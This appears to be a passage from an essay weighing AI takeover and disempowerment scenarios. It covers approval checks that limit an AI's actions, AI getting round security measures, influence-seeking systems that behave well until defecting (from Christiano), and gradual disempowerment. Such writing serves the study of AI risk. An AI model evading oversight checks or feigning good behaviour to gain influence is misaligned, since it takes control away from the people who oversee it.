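An AI that could do irreversible harm might not want to. Salib adopts the usual argument that it might want to, which is that an AI of any ability could have almost any goal, and that power and resources are useful for most goals. Harmful aims could be possible without being likely, and their likelihood depends on how developers train an AI rather than on how much hardware it has. Harmful aims can also come from people, such as terrorists who use an obedient AI to design a weapon.

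Opportunity is easier to limit. Luuk uses "control" for the actions that an AI has the access and permission to carry out, and recommends restricting it. In one digital simulation, 10 of the 100 steps had to wait for authorisation. These waits reduced the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold, because a more intelligent agent spends little time on bad ideas but waits just as long for approval.

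Such checks would work against an AI of any ability, as long as it could not get round them. But finding ways round security measures is one of the skills that might make an AI dangerous. People who approve requests all day may also stop reading them carefully, and companies have a reason to relax restrictions because they make AI less useful.

### Harm without sudden gains

All of this assumes that the harm comes quickly. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who replied to Felten, argued that AI's effects would probably build up more gradually. In the "slow takeoff" he expected, the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this would be much faster than today's growth of about 3% a year, at which the economy takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

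Christiano thought a slow takeoff could still be dangerous. His *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes two ways it could go wrong. In the first, AI systems might become very good at goals people can measure, such as reducing reported crimes, while the goals people care about, such as preventing crime, receive less and less attention. As the systems grew more complicated, people would lose the ability to correct them. In the second, some systems might come to seek influence and behave well for as long as that was the best way to get it. A war or natural disaster could then set off a chain of failures from which people could not recover.

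*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over governments and companies even if AI systems never conspire or suddenly become more capable. These institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do most of that work more cheaply, they need people less. States funded mainly by oil are a partial precedent, since they are often less responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need. Losing influence in one area could also speed up its loss in others. For instance, companies that no longer employed many people could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suited them.

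A ceiling well above human ability would not prevent this, because AI would only need to do most jobs about as well as people and at a lower cost. The amount of hardware matters more. At the rate in the earlier example, the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could support about 14 million copies of a large model. Working around the clock, they would match the hours of about 55 million people, or 1.5% of the world's workforce. If hardware kept growing at its recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, it could match the hours of the whole workforce in about four and a half years. This estimate is rough because companies also need chips for training, a copy writes much faster than a person, and many jobs require a body. But it suggests that a shortage of chips would delay such a change rather than prevent it.

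The weak point of the argument is that people would have years to notice and object. They could tax the owners of AI, reserve certain decisions for humans, or vote for parties that promised to do so. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this difficult, since a company or country that held back would fall behind. That is plausible, but people have restrained profitable technologies before, and nobody knows whether they would act before losing the political power to do so.

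### Danger before self-improvement

An AI could also be dangerous as soon as people finish training it. Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), suggest that the first general AI might be too messy inside to work out how to improve itself, yet still be able to develop nanotechnology and kill everyone. They say MIRI talked so much about self-improvement to answer the many people at the time who thought AI could never far surpass humans, and that this argument did not imply an AI would have to improve itself before becoming dangerous.

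A commenter disputes this history, pointing out that MIRI, under its earlier name, planned to build a self-improving seed AI itself. Self-improvement does seem to have been central to MIRI's expectations, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If people can train a model above the danger threshold, it matters little whether the model can then improve its own code.

Soares and Bensinger give no evidence that an AI could master nanotechnology so early, and Luuk's point about slow experiments applies especially here. Their argument is stronger for skills that a model could learn in training, such as breaking into computers. The important speed would then be the gain in capability from one model to the next, because a large enough gain leaves no moderately dangerous model to learn from.

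These scenarios differ in how much they depend on speed and in what kind of ceiling would prevent them.

| Scenario | Does AI have to improve itself? | Do gains have to outpace the response? | Ceiling that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Below the danger threshold |
| A model that is dangerous once trained | No | Only if earlier models gave a warning | Below the danger threshold |
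| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | Below the ability to do most work more cheaply than people |

Speed is therefore not the only thing that could make AI dangerous. Fast gains could leave people no chance to respond, but so could depending on AI so heavily that they no longer want to limit it or no longer can. Slowing AI down helps directly with the first problem, but it helps with the second only if people use the extra time to decide which powers to keep.

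Speed can also turn a gradual problem into a sudden one. If people would lose most of their influence over thirty years at the present pace, a tenfold speedup would cut that to three years, which is less than the full term of most parliaments.
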